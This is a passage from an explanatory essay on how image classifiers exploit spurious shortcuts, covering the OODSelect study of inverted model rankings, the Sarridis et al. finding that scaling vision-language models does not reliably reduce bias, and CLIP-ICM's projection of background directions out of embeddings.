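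|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one collection | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

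The chest X-rays give the strongest result. On a selection of 30,000, or 42% of the test set, both kinds of correlation were −0.99, so the networks' order was almost exactly reversed. The results for hospital 5 and the sketches are much weaker, and their positive rank correlations suggest that a few unusual networks produced the negative figures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their findings, but that is true for only some of the datasets.

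Anyone who searches thousands of pictures for a subset that shows a particular pattern should expect to find one. With only two networks, it would be easy to find a subset on which the weaker one scores higher. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, both networks get the same result on 700, only the stronger is right on 200, and only the weaker is right on 100. A subset could include all 700 ties, the 100 pictures that only the weaker network gets right, and 99 of the 200 that only the stronger gets right. The weaker network would then lead by one picture on a subset that contains about 90% of the test set.

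The fourth step checks whether the search merely exploited accidents of particular networks. If it had, the pattern would vanish when other networks labelled the same pictures, and it doesn't. The researchers also ran the search on some families of networks and the check on others, so that, for example, they never used ResNets for both. On the chest X-rays, the correlation became weaker but stayed negative. Random selections of the same size usually kept the positive correlation of the whole test set, and selections of different sizes overlapped more than chance would explain. I think these results establish that pictures of this kind exist, at least in the X-rays and in the slides from hospital 4.

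It does not establish how many there are. In the two-network example, the weaker network does better on 100 pictures, while the selection contains 899. A large selection can likewise include both pictures on which better networks do worse and many that make no difference. The 77% for chest X-rays is an upper limit on how far the first kind can be diluted by the second before the correlation disappears, not the share of patients whom a shortcut harms.

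These checks also don't show that a shortcut is the cause. If an annotator has labelled a coyote as a bobcat, a network that is better at recognising coyotes will more reliably get that picture "wrong", and so will networks outside the search. Differences in how hospitals define an abnormal X-ray would have the same effect, and the X-ray collections in this study did follow different annotation guidelines.

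Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out label noise by examining the pictures that most networks misclassified. The correlation on these pictures was usually near zero, but if nearly every network fails on a picture, there is hardly any variation left to correlate. On the X-rays, however, the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 pictures misclassified most often.

The content of the selected pictures would be better evidence. At the camera location in Terra Incognita, the pictures left out tended to resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected ones included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selection had a finding in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the whole test set, while the share of normal X-rays barely changed. The researchers also used language and vision models to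 describe what distinguished the selections. The descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, but the researchers found them unreliable. Nobody has yet run the experiment needed to test the causal account, which is to edit the frost or infrared light out of the selected pictures and check whether the networks' ranking returns to normal.

### Whether scale can replace intervention

A model trained on billions of pictures from the web has probably seen cows on beaches. Such variety could partly substitute for an intervention. In the cow-and-camel example, the best rule switches from background to shape once about 22% of the pictures have random backgrounds, whether a researcher added those pictures or a large enough collection happened to include them.

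Web-scale training also makes it harder to say what counts as a new environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretrained networks can already contain information about a benchmark's test data. It recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels, which seem to leak less of this information, and testing each trained network in several environments. Evaluators can also divide the test pictures by how well the pretrained model already matches each one to its class name. Accuracy on the poorly matched pictures better measures what further training has added.

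Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models such as CLIP on the pictures selected with OODSelect. The negative correlations disappeared, and the new correlations ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on the datasets' training environments and so had no particular reason to have learned the same shortcuts. The models may also have seen the public test pictures during pretraining.

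Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, looked for shortcuts that such models learn in pretraining. They tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), pretrained on collections of 13 million to 12.8 billion pictures with text. Without further training, each model classified a picture by choosing the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a pickup car".

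The researchers tested the models on ImageNet, on hair colour in CelebA, where gender can be a misleading cue, and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can be misleading. For UrbanCars, they used phrases naming types of car, such as "sedan" and "jeep", because "urban car" would itself have referred to the background. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
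|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet but no better on the worst group of UrbanCars. Choosing a model by its ImageNet score would be risky, because three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

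A breakdown of UrbanCars by what misleads the model shows where size stops helping:

| Misleading clues | Correlation of accuracy with model size | With number of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps when the context is right. The table is consistent with this explanation but also with others, since nobody changed one model's use of context while holding everything else fixed.

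The raw correlations reflect many differences between models, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.6 points. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 comparisons, lower in 13 and equal in one, and it was 4.2 points lower on average.

This is weak evidence that size does harm. It is safer to conclude that size does not reliably help. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models, and the same model appears in several of them. The results are also erratic. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. Nearly all the average loss comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. By my calculation from the published figures, their nine comparisons average a loss of 14.9 points, while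 the other 17 average a gain of 1.5.

The results also depend on how the phrases are worded. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 standard phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still small but would be statistically significant with 194 models. The correlation between the number of training images and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

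Training data predicts robustness better than model size does. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the similarly large but unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. The researchers attribute the whole gap of about 25 points to the filtering.

Other rows of their results make this doubtful. Models trained on DataComp-1B, another filtered collection, averaged 62.0%, the same as models trained on CommonPool-1B, which comes from the same source without the filtering. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, also a curated collection, averaged 49.7%, less than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. The models in these averages differ in design as well as in data, and DFNDR-2B adds a further step, called dataset reinforcement, to the filtering. Filters usually look for pictures that match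 their captions. A typical photograph of a cow on grass matches its caption well, so there is no obvious reason why such a filter should weaken the link between cows and grass.

These models divide a picture into square patches, and smaller patches seem to help somewhat. In seven matched comparisons, widening the patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. Perhaps smaller patches make it easier to separate a car from what is next to it. On CelebA, where the face fills much of the picture, the larger patches made little difference.

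Among the models for which the paper gives individual results, the best on UrbanCars scored 86.4% and was far from the largest. Alavi's network trained with ERM scored only 20.0%, but its training images contained the spurious correlations, and exact edits to those images raised the score to 94.1%. A large pretrained model therefore seems a good starting point unless the shortcut is known, in which case a direct intervention is better. Sarridis and colleagues did not test proprietary models or any with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger multimodal models now in use.

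The two approaches can also be combined. CLIP-ICM is a method that applies the causal account to CLIP's features. It uses interventional data to estimate a linear projection that keeps the features which stay the same across environments, and then classifies pictures with those. Zaazou and Thomas's finding that CLIP's list of numbers for a composite picture is close to a sum of an object part and a background part helps to explain why this might work. Write o for the object part and b for the background part. For the same cow on two backgrounds,

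v(cow, grass) − v(cow, sand) ≈ b(grass) − b(sand)

Subtracting the embedding of a cow on sand from that of a cow on grass cancels out the cow and leaves a direction that represents the difference in background. Removing this direction from every image's embedding makes a classifier unable to tell grass from sand, without retraining the model.

The projection may also remove part of what distinguishes the animals. If the direction from camel to cow is at 60 degrees to the direction from sand to grass, 87% of the distance between the animals remains, but at 20 degrees only 34% remains. The projection removes only the directions in which the edited pictures differ, so someone still has to decide what to change in them.
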